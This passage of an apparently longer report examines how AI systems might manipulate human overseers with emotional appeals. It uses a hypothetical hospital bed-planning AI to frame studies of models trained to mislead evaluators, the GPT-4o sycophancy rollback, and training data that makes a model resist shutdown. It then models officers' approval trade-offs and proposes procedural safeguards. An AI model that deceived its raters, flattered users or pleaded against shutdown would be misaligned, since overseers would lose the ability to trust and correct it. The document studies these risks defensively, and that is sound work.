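Paid raters are harder to target than the hospital's duty officer, because a model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer and can learn only what works on raters in general. Suppose the supplier of the bed-planning system retrains it every month on which of its requests the officers approved. The system has read the officers' messages and has data on who is on shift, so it could learn that one of them approves almost anything that mentions a child.

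### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

Besides flattering the reader, an answer can score better than it deserves by looking right when it isn't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested such answers on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish what the developer wants (correct answers), what a hurried person approves, and what the preference model rewards. Training works directly only on the last of these, so it improves correctness only as far as the three agree.

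Researchers trained small models on two tasks and then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

| What training rewarded | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
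|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with arguments that people had found convincing | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers of the kind that users of a public comparison site preferred | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen steady progress, but much of the change was that mistakes had become harder for the evaluators to find. The students made more errors when evaluating programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540.

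The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, where the original had often contradicted itself. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to write. None of this involved pity or guilt. The programming result is also only indirect evidence about human approval, because Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings for that task and used two simple tests instead.

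The experiment shows that the second term in the formula can be anything that raises a rating without improving the answer, such as a confident tone, a page of figures or a sad story. The AI systems that persuaded people best did so by making many factual claims, so training on approval may well push models towards that style before it pushes them towards emotional appeals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

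OpenAI ran into this problem the following year. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for being too flattering. The update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

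OpenAI explained that the update had added a score to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rating formula shows how this can happen. Suppose *b* starts at 0.2 and two changes each raise it by 0.04. With either change alone, *b* is 0.24 and the plain answer still gets the higher rating. With both, *b* is 0.28 and the flattering answer gets the higher rating, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

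The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. But the company measured this partly by the same thumbs-up clicks it had just trained the model to earn, so the test was unlikely to expose the problem. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but managers trusted the good test results over that impression. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

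OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all, in a comment quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is uncertain how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

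### What users rate highly

In a 2025 study that Sharma and colleagues summarise, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people became less willing to make peace after discussing a real quarrel with a sycophantic AI.

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, measured how often conversations carry this kind of risk. They used Anthropic's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions.

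Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks were more common on emotional topics, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

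When the AI distorted a user's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and seldom by making things up. The user then came back with a bolder version of the suspicion. A duty officer could easily start such an exchange by asking the bed-planning system, at the end of a bad night, whether a decision was right.

The ratings came from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only when users showed signs, often regret, of having acted or judged against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude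 wrote for them and then felt it didn't sound like them.

The people who click these buttons may not be typical, and each click rated a whole conversation. No one can tell whether the same users would have preferred a franker answer. But a developer who trained a model on these clicks alone would be rewarding the riskier conversations.

Anthropic doesn't train on clicks alone, and a further test suggests that this helps. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited unhealthy deference, collected 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best. Giving the model more answers to choose from barely changed how often it picked a risky one. It showed no strong preference for or against such answers, whereas users apparently liked them. The prompts were artificial and the software that graded the answers was inconsistent,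 so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Resistance to shutdown from harmless-looking data

Preference training can strengthen only behavior that a model already shows sometimes, so raters can reward emotional pleas only if the model produces them. System cards show that some models plead against being replaced, and one possible source of this behavior is training data unrelated to replacement.

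In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built software to find training data that changes a model's behaviour in ways the data's content doesn't suggest. The software produced 6,575 small training sets of this kind, most of about 150 questions and answers. One of the eight behaviours they looked for was resisting shutdown, which they defined to include arguing against the decision, trying to delay it, asking to be copied, and playing on the user's guilt.

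One of these sets contains a vegan dinner menu, advice on avoiding crowds in Japan and an explanation of how language models work. A small model trained on this set received a message that its company was closing and that everything, including the model, would be deleted. It replied with a question about whether it could do anything to prevent this. The effect was small, as only 6 of the model's 80 replies to such messages showed any resistance.

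In a follow-up, Ye and colleagues retrained the model on 540 sets of data that their software had found for 18 behaviours. Among the sets that reproduced their intended effect, 71% also made the model resist shutdown more than ordinary training data did. Most of these had been chosen for other behaviours, such as flirting or getting sums wrong.

The software had searched specifically for data with strange effects, so the 71% figure doesn't show how common this effect is in normal training data. The test also used only one very small model, with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate answers, without using ratings. Ye and colleagues suggested a fairly mundane explanation for a similar pattern in an earlier sample. The original model often answered questions about its shutdown with stock disclaimers, and the extra training may simply have made it more willing to engage with those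 questions.

Still, a developer who finds a model pleading for its life shouldn't assume that raters taught it to. If such pleas first appeared as a side effect and raters responded to them warmly, preference training would presumably strengthen them, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Reading the data is a poor safeguard. Twenty-one machine learning researchers read samples and guessed which behaviour each set would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown".

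### Changing what training rewards

Developers can avoid the problem most directly by rewarding what they want instead of someone's impression of it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Rewarding correctness sets *b* to zero in the formula. This works for programs and questions with known answers, but there is no answer key for whether a message to a grieving user was kind enough or a request to a duty officer was fair.

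Another remedy is to ask people to rate answers later. Emotional effects usually fade, while the results of good or bad advice become clearer. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and only a third of each answer's emotional effect remains after a week. The flattering answer's rating falls from 0.87 to 0.69 and the plain one's from 0.83 to 0.81, so the plain answer now rates higher. The duty officer would also know by then whether the access had helped any patient.

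Sharma and colleagues suggest training on users' long-term outcomes, but didn't test this. A delayed rating helps only if the person has learned something in the meantime. In their results, people who regretted sending a message written by Claude had seen what it led to, and their ratings were low. Most of those who had come to believe something false showed no regret, and they might well give another thumbs-up if asked again a week later.

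It also has practical problems. Many people won't reply, and those who do may not remember which of forty answers helped them. The delay could even create a new incentive, since a model rewarded after a month can score well by keeping the user attached and untroubled until then. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long periods improve. In their own attempts, with conversations of up to ten steps, they found no clear increase in harm, which they attribute to unstable training.

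Developers can also filter the ratings. Williams and colleagues had a second AI model remove conversations in which users had rewarded harmful answers. This often reduced the harm, but none of the versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The examples did improve its scores on safety tests, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

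Detecting problems from a model's internal activity has also had mixed results. One method identified deliberately planted sabotage almost perfectly in earlier research, but it did little better than guessing on the faulty programs that Wen and colleagues obtained from their own training. Those tests date from 2024, and newer tools may do better.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model that behaved badly even if users liked it. These checks use evidence other than the ratings that caused the problem, but they depend on managers acting on testers' unease even when the metrics look good, which managers failed to do in April 2025.

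Penalising emotional effect outright, by making *b* negative, would discourage honest alarm as well as flattery. Suppose the bed-planning system detects a dangerous dose. A clear warning has a quality of 0.9 and an emotional effect of 0.9, and a vague note about a "possible discrepancy" has a quality of 0.7 and an effect of 0.1. If *b* is −0.3, the warning scores 0.63 and the note scores 0.67. The system would learn to send the note, which the officer might leave until morning.

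## The trade-off between responding to distress and resisting manipulation

A duty officer who distrusts every alarming message will leave some real emergencies until morning, while one who trusts them all will let attackers in. An officer's responsiveness is the share of genuine appeals they act on, and their resistance is the share of manipulative appeals they refuse. An officer can easily raise either one by lowering the other, but needs better information to raise both.

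### Counting the two kinds of mistake

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's duty officers receive 100 appeals a year, 90 genuine and 10 manipulative. A responsive officer acts on 90% of the genuine appeals and 60% of the manipulative ones. A guarded officer acts on 50% of the genuine appeals and 10% of the manipulative ones. Yielding to one manipulative appeal is as bad as ignoring *c* genuine ones.

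Suppose ignoring a genuine appeal does one unit of harm and yielding to a manipulative one does *c* units. The responsive officer ignores 9 genuine appeals and yields to 6 manipulative ones, for a total harm of 9 + 6*c*. The guarded officer ignores 45 and yields to 1, for a total of 45 + *c*. The totals are equal when 5*c* = 36, or *c* = 7.2. Guardedness is therefore worthwhile only if one successful manipulation does more harm than about seven neglected emergencies.

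The value of *c* depends on what the sender is asking for. If a false appeal gets a ward an extra nurse for the night, it wastes a few hours of work, and *c* may be below 1. If it lets an AI system rewrite every medication record in the hospital, *c* could be 50 or more. The same officer should be easy to persuade about the nurse and hard to persuade about the records, so no single level of skepticism suits every request.

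Acting on a false appeal does *c* times as much harm as refusing a genuine one, so the officer should act when the odds that an appeal is genuine are better than *c* to 1. Before the officer reads the message, those odds are 9 to 1. If *c* is 5, the officer should act unless something looks wrong. If *c* is 36, the officer should refuse unless the appeal has some feature that is more than four times as common in honest appeals as in false ones. Confirmation by a call to the ward might well meet that standard, but a sad story rarely does, because an impostor can write one as easily as a nurse can.

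### Attackers who learn what works

The share of false appeals is unlikely to stay at 10%, because attackers can see which hospitals say yes. With 90 genuine appeals and *M* false ones, being guarded is the better policy when *c* is above 72 ÷ *M*. The threshold is 7.2 with 10 false appeals, as before, and falls to 2.4 with 30.

At a hospital where *c* is 5 and attackers make 10 false appeals a year, the total harm is 39 if officers are responsive and 50 if they are guarded, so responsiveness is the better policy. If attackers then learn that six in ten false appeals succeed and start sending 30 a year, the harm rises to 99 with responsive officers and 60 with guarded ones. If the officers become guarded, some attackers will probably give up, and responsiveness may become the less harmful policy again. A hospital that sets its policy by last year's figures could switch back and forth indefinitely.

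In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Against Empathy* (2016), Paul Bloom, a critic of empathy, gave two examples of sympathy encouraging exploitation. He cited the journalist Linda Polman, who reported that warlords in Sierra Leone, when asked why they cut off children's limbs, answered in effect that they did it for the foreigners. Aid agencies came only where there had been an atrocity, and the warlords taxed them. Bloom also said that giving money to child beggars in India and Africa supports criminal organisations that enslave and often maim children.

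These anecdotes are second-hand and don't show how much of the cruelty the aid or the money caused, but they reveal a weakness in sorting appeals into genuine and false. The children's suffering was real, so a donor who checked the facts would have found the appeal true. The appeal was still a case of moral coercion, in which the adversary creates the need, and a donor could recognise this only by asking who profits when people respond.

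Nobody seems to have measured how quickly attackers adapt to the people who approve requests, but attackers who use software to test their wording need much less patience than a warlord did.

### Moving the threshold or telling appeals apart

Psychologists analyse choices like the officer's with signal detection theory, which treats each appeal as having a score for how convincing it looks. Genuine appeals score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, and the officer acts on every appeal above some threshold. Raising the threshold stops more false appeals but also more genuine ones. To accept fewer false appeals and reject fewer genuine ones, the officer has to reduce the overlap.

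The measure *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. It is about 1.0 for the responsive officer and about 1.3 for the guarded officer. They are almost equally good at telling appeals apart and differ mainly in where they set the threshold.

Now suppose that officers check each appeal, perhaps by ringing the ward, and so act on 85% of the genuine appeals and 10% of the false ones. Their *d′* rises to about 2.3. If each check counts as a loss of 0.1, the total loss is 13.5 for the genuine appeals they miss, *c* for the false one they accept and 10 for the checks, or 23.5 + *c*. This is 21.5 lower than the loss from guardedness for any *c*, and lower than the loss from responsiveness when *c* is above 2.9. For requests where a mistake matters less than that, the officer may as well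 say yes without checking.

The table gives the total cost of each policy when *c* is 5 and there are 90 genuine appeals.

| False appeals | Responsive | Guarded | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 50 | 28.5 |
| 20 | 69 | 55 | 34.5 |
| 30 | 99 | 60 | 40.5 |
| 60 | 189 | 75 | 58.5 |

Checking has the lowest loss in every row, though attackers increase its loss too. Guardedness would do better only with more than 225 false appeals, when officers would be spending most of their effort checking lies. With 10 false appeals, checking does worse than guardedness if each check adds a loss of more than 0.315, which could happen if patients deteriorate while the officer waits for someone to answer the phone.

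These figures assume that a check reveals something, but officers who rely on how sincere an appeal seems may gain very little. Baker, Ten Brinke and Porter (2013), in *Will Get Fooled Again*, showed 116 people videos of 20 real pleas for the return of a missing relative. In half of them, the person pleading was responsible for the disappearance or murder. Jarrett (2012), in *People with high emotional intelligence are more easily duped by fakers*, reports that the viewers were undergraduates and did no better than chance at picking out the liars.

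Someone who does no better than chance at telling genuine appeals from false ones acts on the same share of each. In the hospital example, the best policy for such an officer is to approve everything if *c* is below 9 and nothing if it is above 9, so the hospital would lose nothing by replacing the officer's judgement with a fixed rule.

Emotional skill didn't help the viewers either. Those who were better at perceiving and expressing emotion had a lower *d′*, and those with higher overall emotional intelligence were more confident and felt more sympathy for the liars. Jarrett reports that how upset the viewers felt accounted for the link between emotional skill and poor judgement, perhaps because it kept them from examining the videos closely. This is a correlation among students who couldn't check anything, and the liars had an overwhelming motive to be convincing, but it still counts against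 the idea that a sensitive officer will sense when something is wrong.

### Bloom's case for detachment

If feeling someone's distress makes people worse at judging it, perhaps overseers should try to feel less of it. Bloom argues for this, though he objects only to empathy that involves feeling what another person feels. He favours compassion and does not object to understanding other people's minds, which he considers morally neutral because con men and torturers are good at it too.

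Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. He asks his audience to imagine a vaccine programme that kills one little girl. The authorities would probably shut it down even if it was saving many other children, because people can feel for her family but not for the children who would have died without it. The message about six-year-old Maya likewise left out every other patient on the ward.

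Empathy can also make people vindictive. Bloom's group told volunteers about a fictional atrocity against journalists in Egypt or Kenya and asked how the American government should respond. The more empathic the volunteers were, the more they favoured military action. Bloom also thinks that sharing patients' pain would wear doctors and therapists out, and that the best ones understand and care about their patients without doing so. His uncle, who had cancer, liked doctors who were calm and clear and did not mirror his anxiety.

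Bloom cites Batson's experiment with Sheri, but it measured something closer to concern than to shared pain. Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy and its discontents*, make the same complaint about much of the research Bloom cites. They find his definition of compassion vague and think that compassion has many of the same biases as empathy. Their main example is that people care less as the number of victims grows, though some of the best-known findings of that kind have since failed to replicate. Their general point still seems right, because compassion was enough to bias people's feedback in the experiment with the badly written essay.

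Västfjäll and colleagues add that unemotional calculation is also subject to biases. People may prefer saving 20 lives out of 25 to saving 22 out of 300, which earlier research attributed to faulty weighing of costs and benefits. An officer who ignored Maya's fever and looked only at percentages could still make the wrong choice.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, favor disciplining empathy over removing it. They understand empathy as imagining what another person feels, which people can do deliberately as well as automatically. Someone who hears that they will be in severe pain next year feels little fear, but can reason that the pain will be as real as pain now and then choose to imagine it. Similarly, a person can imagine the suffering of any one member of a large group and remember that every other member's suffering is equally real.

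An officer who has just read about Maya could briefly imagine a patient in another bed whose dose a corrupted record has doubled. Persson and Savulescu admit that deliberate imagining is weaker than spontaneous imagining, so the officer would probably still lean towards Maya. Nobody asked Batson's volunteers to imagine the children whom Sheri would overtake. An experiment that asked volunteers to do this would test the proposal directly.

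The two sides disagree most about what would happen if people stopped empathising. Persson and Savulescu fear that people would lose their concern for others, and even for their own future selves. Bloom grants that reasoning alone doesn't move anyone to act, but thinks other motives are enough. He points out that children aged one to three show kindness and concern, while the kind of empathy he criticises develops later and less reliably. A hospital doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because it can't choose what its officers feel, only what they do before acting on a feeling.

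### What happens to judgement when emotion is damaged

Some people have lost much of their capacity for sympathy through brain damage, and their judgements give some idea of what thorough detachment would be like. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that people need for normal social emotions. The patients' intelligence was generally intact, but they showed much less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than other people. Koenigs and colleagues compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain.

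Everyone read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. The patients answered like the others when the scenario had no moral content or involved only indirect harm, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. They all refused to do things that hardly anyone defends, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed from the others only on 13 hard dilemmas, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a group of people. The odds that they would endorse the harmful act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other patients.

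Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios did not set good consequences against duty. They asked five moral philosophers to sort the scenarios, and only 8 of the 13 hard dilemmas were judged clear cases of this conflict. Koenigs and colleagues then reanalysed their data using this sorting. The patients chose the act with the better overall consequences 71% of the time, compared with 51% and 49% in the other two groups. When the choice was between duty and self-interest, all three groups mostly chose duty.

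The finding withstood the objection, but it rests on only six patients and doesn't show who judged better. Someone who thinks the choice should depend on how many people are harmed may prefer the patients' answers. The finding does suggest that people can apply familiar rules without much feeling, and that feeling affects their judgement when rules and consequences conflict. An attacker who uses moral coercion creates that kind of conflict. An officer who feels little aversion to harming one person to protect several would be an easier target, since the attacker would only have to threaten enough people.

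Blunted emotion also doesn't seem to protect people from being fooled. In *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (2012), Asp, Manzel and colleagues showed misleading advertisements to 18 patients with damage to the same region, 21 with damage outside the prefrontal cortex and 10 healthy people. One advertisement praised the "American Quality" of luggage made in Mexico. On a scale from 1 (complete belief in the misleading claim) to 7 (complete disbelief), the first group averaged 3.89, compared with 5.25 and 5.10 for the other two groups. The first group was also more inclined to buy the products, and the pattern held even when a disclaimer corrected the claim.

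Asp and colleagues explain this with a theory that people at first believe whatever they understand, and that doubt is a kind of feeling that marks an idea as false. If they are right, an officer's unease about a request is worth keeping. But damage to this region does more than reduce sympathy. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that patients with this damage also reject unfair offers of real money more often than other people do, which doesn't look like a simple lack of emotion. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* describes research in which such patients judged acts by their outcomes and neglected intentions. An officer who did this might dismiss a failed attempt at fraud because it did no harm.

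A detached officer without brain damage would presumably keep these abilities, so the patients are a poor guide to the effects of training in detachment. But ordinary people's answers suggest something similar. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* reports that earlier research found that people with more empathic concern give more weight to moral norms against harm. Sympathy may make an officer want to bend a rule for Maya, but it may also make the officer reluctant to harm anyone else for her sake.

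### Anger and loyalty as deterrents

Emotions can also change how other people behave. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises the economist Robert Frank's theory that emotions work as commitment devices, holding people to a course of action they would abandon if they calculated coolly.

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes two of Frank's examples. In the first, a farmer wants to stop a neighbour's cattle from straying into his wheat, but suing over the damage would cost, say, 3,000 dollars when the damage is only 1,000. If the farmer only counts money, he won't sue, and the neighbour knows it. If he would be furious enough to sue anyway, the neighbour will mend the fence, and the farmer never has to sue. In the second, two friends want to open a restaurant where one will cook and the other will keep the books. Each could cheat the other, so the business depends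 on both being too prone to guilt to do it.

At the hospital, an officer known to get angry enough to spend a week tracing a fake appeal, even at some personal sacrifice, may receive fewer of them. If this reputation halves the number of false appeals from 10 to 5, the responsive officer's total falls from 9 + 6*c* to 9 + 3*c*, with no loss of responsiveness to genuine appeals. Loyalty also protects against exploitation, since there is no point in trying to bribe an officer whose loyalty to the patients would keep them from selling access.

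The benefit depends on honest people not fearing the officer too. If *c* is 5, halving the false appeals saves 15. That saving would disappear if about 17 nurses kept quiet about real emergencies for fear of being accused of lying. Anger deters people only if the officer can find them or they care what the officer thinks, so it should work better on a pushy supplier than on an anonymous attacker or an automated messaging program.

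The theory itself is open to doubt. Emotions can deter cheats or attract honest partners only if others can recognise them, and the viewers in Baker's study couldn't tell real distress from fake. People who have known an officer for years have more evidence to judge by. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank relies on an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier, roughly that it is rational to adopt a policy of cooperating with other cooperators and to keep to it even when cheating would be to one's advantage. Critics have attacked that idea severely, partly because it is unclear why a rational person would keep to the policy once the chance to cheat arrives. The criticism is less of a problem for someone who isn't calculating at that moment, as an angry farmer may not be.

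Manipulators can also exploit anger and loyalty. Gregg Bergersen kept passing documents to a man he thought was his friend. A false report that a colleague has betrayed the hospital could make an officer angry at the wrong person. A predictable emotion, like a fixed policy of refusing threats, deters some adversaries but gives others something to exploit.

### Whether people can learn compassion without distress

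Bloom's alternative to empathy depends on whether people can care about someone in pain without becoming distressed themselves. The best-known evidence comes from the neuroscientist Tania Singer's research group. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, Klimecki-Lenz and colleagues (2014) trained volunteers first to share other people's feelings and then in compassion. At each stage, the volunteers watched videos of people suffering while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

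After the empathy training, the videos made the volunteers feel worse, and activity rose in brain regions that earlier research had linked to empathy for pain. The compassion training reversed the rise in bad feelings and increased good ones, and activity rose in a separate network that includes the ventral striatum and the medial orbitofrontal cortex. A comparison group that received memory training showed no such increase in bad feelings.

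The study supports a distinction between compassion and empathic distress, but it was small and awkwardly designed. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* records that 25 women had the empathy and compassion training and 28 had the memory training, and that the researchers didn't assign them at random. Each course lasted one six-hour day, with practice at home. The amount of practice made no detectable difference to the results. The compassion course always followed the empathy course, so some of the recovery might have come simply from stopping the practice of sharing pain.

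In *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of the training from those of people's expectations about it. They randomly assigned 57 people to three groups for four weeks. All three groups heard a short story about a suffering person each day. One group also practised compassion meditation with an app, and another used a saltwater nasal spray that the researchers described as a hormone that increases compassion. The third group only heard the stories.

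Compared with hearing the stories alone, the meditation increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex when people heard about someone's suffering. The increase relative to the fake hormone showed up only under a looser statistical test. Ashar and colleagues conclude that expectations explain part of the effect, and note that several earlier studies found little or no difference in compassion between this kind of meditation and other activities. A later randomised trial of app-based training, *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, found a small gain in compassion for others, of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations.

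So people can probably learn to care with somewhat less distress, though a few weeks of practice won't change them much. That could help an overseer, because an officer who finds a message unbearable may approve the request just to feel better, while a calmer one can take the time to ring the ward. It should also help officers stay in the job without burning out or becoming cynical.

But none of these studies tested whether compassion training helps people resist false appeals, and it might make them more susceptible. Suppose the training makes the responsive officer act on 95% of genuine appeals instead of 90%, and on 70% of false ones instead of 60%. The total changes from 9 + 6*c* to 4.5 + 7*c*, which is an improvement only if *c* is below 4.5. The officer would be kinder and calmer, but worse at protecting the medication records. Researchers could test the effect by training one group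 of overseers but not another, sending both a mixture of genuine and false appeals, and comparing their *d′*.

### When the AI system's own interests might count

The model fits less well when an AI system appeals on its own behalf. A hospital can find out by morning whether a nurse's report of a wrong dose was true, and over a year it can estimate how many appeals were false. But if a bed-planning system pleads not to be switched off, the hospital may never find out whether switching it off would harm it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) says that uncertainty about whether AI systems have wellbeing may be impossible to eliminate, so overseers may never get the feedback they need to set a sensible threshold.

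Both mistakes could be serious. People may wrong a system that can be harmed if they treat it as a mere tool, and *AI Wellbeing* points out that falling computing costs could soon mean millions of AI agents. If people instead defer to a system that can't be harmed, patients may suffer for nothing, and attackers will learn that they can get what they want by making a machine plead. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns against both errors and argues that treating AI systems as mere objects is not a safe default. It recommends assessing systems for signs of consciousness and similar capacities, and preparing policies for treating them with an appropriate level of concern.

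An officer could use a rough calculation to act without resolving the question. Suppose suspending the bed-planning system has a 5% chance of harming it, and that harm would count as 10 on the scale where an ignored emergency counts as 1. The expected harm is 0.5. If leaving the system running overnight has a 10% chance of causing an injury that counts as 30, the expected harm is 3, so the officer should suspend it. The harm to the system would have to exceed 60 to reverse that decision.

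Permanent deletion might conceivably be that bad for a system that can be harmed, but a suspension protects the patients just as well, and the day staff can undo it. *AI Wellbeing* holds that lowering an AI's wellbeing would be wrong without an offsetting benefit, and the patients' safety is such a benefit. A person who takes the possibility of AI wellbeing seriously can therefore suspend the system and still insist that nobody delete it overnight.

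The system's plea should change these figures very little. It is evidence of feeling only if systems that can feel are more likely to plead than systems that can't. Both kinds would have learned from human writing, in which people facing death often beg for their lives. If 90% of each kind would plead, the chance that this system can be harmed stays at 5%. If 90% of the systems that can feel would plead but only 60% of the others would, the chance rises to about 7%, and the expected harm of a suspension rises from 0.5 to about 0.7.

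A system's calm denial that it has feelings is equally weak evidence. But *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) suggests that researchers could make such reports informative, though not infallible. A report would deserve more weight if the system's other statements about its own workings had proved accurate. Even then, the paper acknowledges, it would not persuade someone who believes that only living organisms can be conscious.

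Responding to pleas also directs concern to the systems that are best at pleading. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* notes that discussions of AI welfare tend to focus on robots and chatbots that seem conscious and charismatic, while many other systems, such as image generators and trading algorithms, lack those features. If any of these other systems had interests, an overseer who relied on pleas would miss them.

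## Procedures and rules that protect overseers

An attacker who wants an approval usually needs the overseer to care about a story, believe it, act before checking it, and have the power to approve alone. A hospital can make each of these conditions harder to meet without asking its duty officers to care less about patients.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list more than twenty measures to protect people who supervise AI agents. They point out that breaks, rotation and separate roles don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they still work when that judgement is failing. But the paper doesn't test any of the measures. Most of the evidence for them comes from banks, hospitals, aviation and nuclear forces, and it is often thin.

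### Settling the criteria in advance

Sympathy influences overseers most when a rule is vague. A hospital can therefore list in advance the conditions that would justify opening the medication records, such as the pharmacy software having been down for an hour while the paper charts are out of date. The officer reviewing a request then checks it against the list and doesn't have to decide whether the patient's case feels serious enough.

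In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, volunteers assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated, and the volunteers tended to consider a quality more important for the job when a man had it. The preference for men disappeared when they had to commit to their criteria before seeing an applicant. The experiment was small and concerned gender rather than pity, but the judges who found a lenient reading of the law for a sick child's father may have been adjusting their standards in the same way.

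Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who review an AI system's recommendations should record their own view before they see the system's. This stops the recommendation from anchoring their judgement and leaves a record for later audits.

A written list helps only if people use it. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world adopted a safety checklist. When hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

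Fixed criteria also fail people whose situation nobody foresaw. *Claude's Constitution* explains that Anthropic prefers firm rules to judgement for its AI model when errors would be severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would reward manipulation. Opening a whole ward's medication records meets all of these conditions, but lending the ward an extra nurse meets hardly any, so the officer can decide requests for a nurse case by case.

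For the remaining hard cases, the hospital needs a way to grant exceptions that doesn't depend on who tells the best story. After the 2013 campaign for the girl who needed new lungs, the American transplant network let doctors ask a national review board to give a child under twelve access to the older patients' list, which they could do even if the child's family had no press campaign.

### Keeping the plea away from the decision

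People find it hard to disregard something they have already heard. Andrew Wistrich and his colleagues found in 2005 that judges were usually influenced by information they knew they should ignore, such as a conversation protected by legal privilege. So telling an officer to disregard the sad part of a message probably helps less than having somebody else read that part instead.

Police forces often divide the work this way in hostage incidents. The negotiator listens to the hostage-taker, while a commander who isn't on the phone decides what to concede. The negotiator can sympathize and still truthfully say that someone else makes the decision.

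Some forensic laboratories also keep irrelevant details of a case from the people who compare fingerprints. In 2006 Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match years earlier, and said that the pair came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five contradicted their earlier judgment and no longer called the pair a match. Five people are too few to show how common such reversals are.

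At the hospital, a colleague could take the call and tell the officer only what is wrong, which patient it affects, what the access would change and who can confirm it. The officer would learn that a six-year-old has a fever but not that she misses her dog. The AI system requesting the access shouldn't write this summary, since it could choose the facts as freely as it chose the original wording.

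The arrangement requires a second person, whom a hospital may not have at five in the morning. The summary may leave out a detail that an experienced officer would have noticed. A frightened parent may feel that nobody with any power is listening, though the colleague can reduce that harm by getting help that needs no exception, such as a doctor at the bedside.

Mitchell and colleagues use "role separation" for a different precaution, which is that nobody who benefits from an AI system's output should approve it. For example, a ward manager under pressure to clear beds would not oversee the bed-planning system. This protects against self-interest, which can lead to a bad approval even without an emotional appeal.

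### Waiting and ringing back

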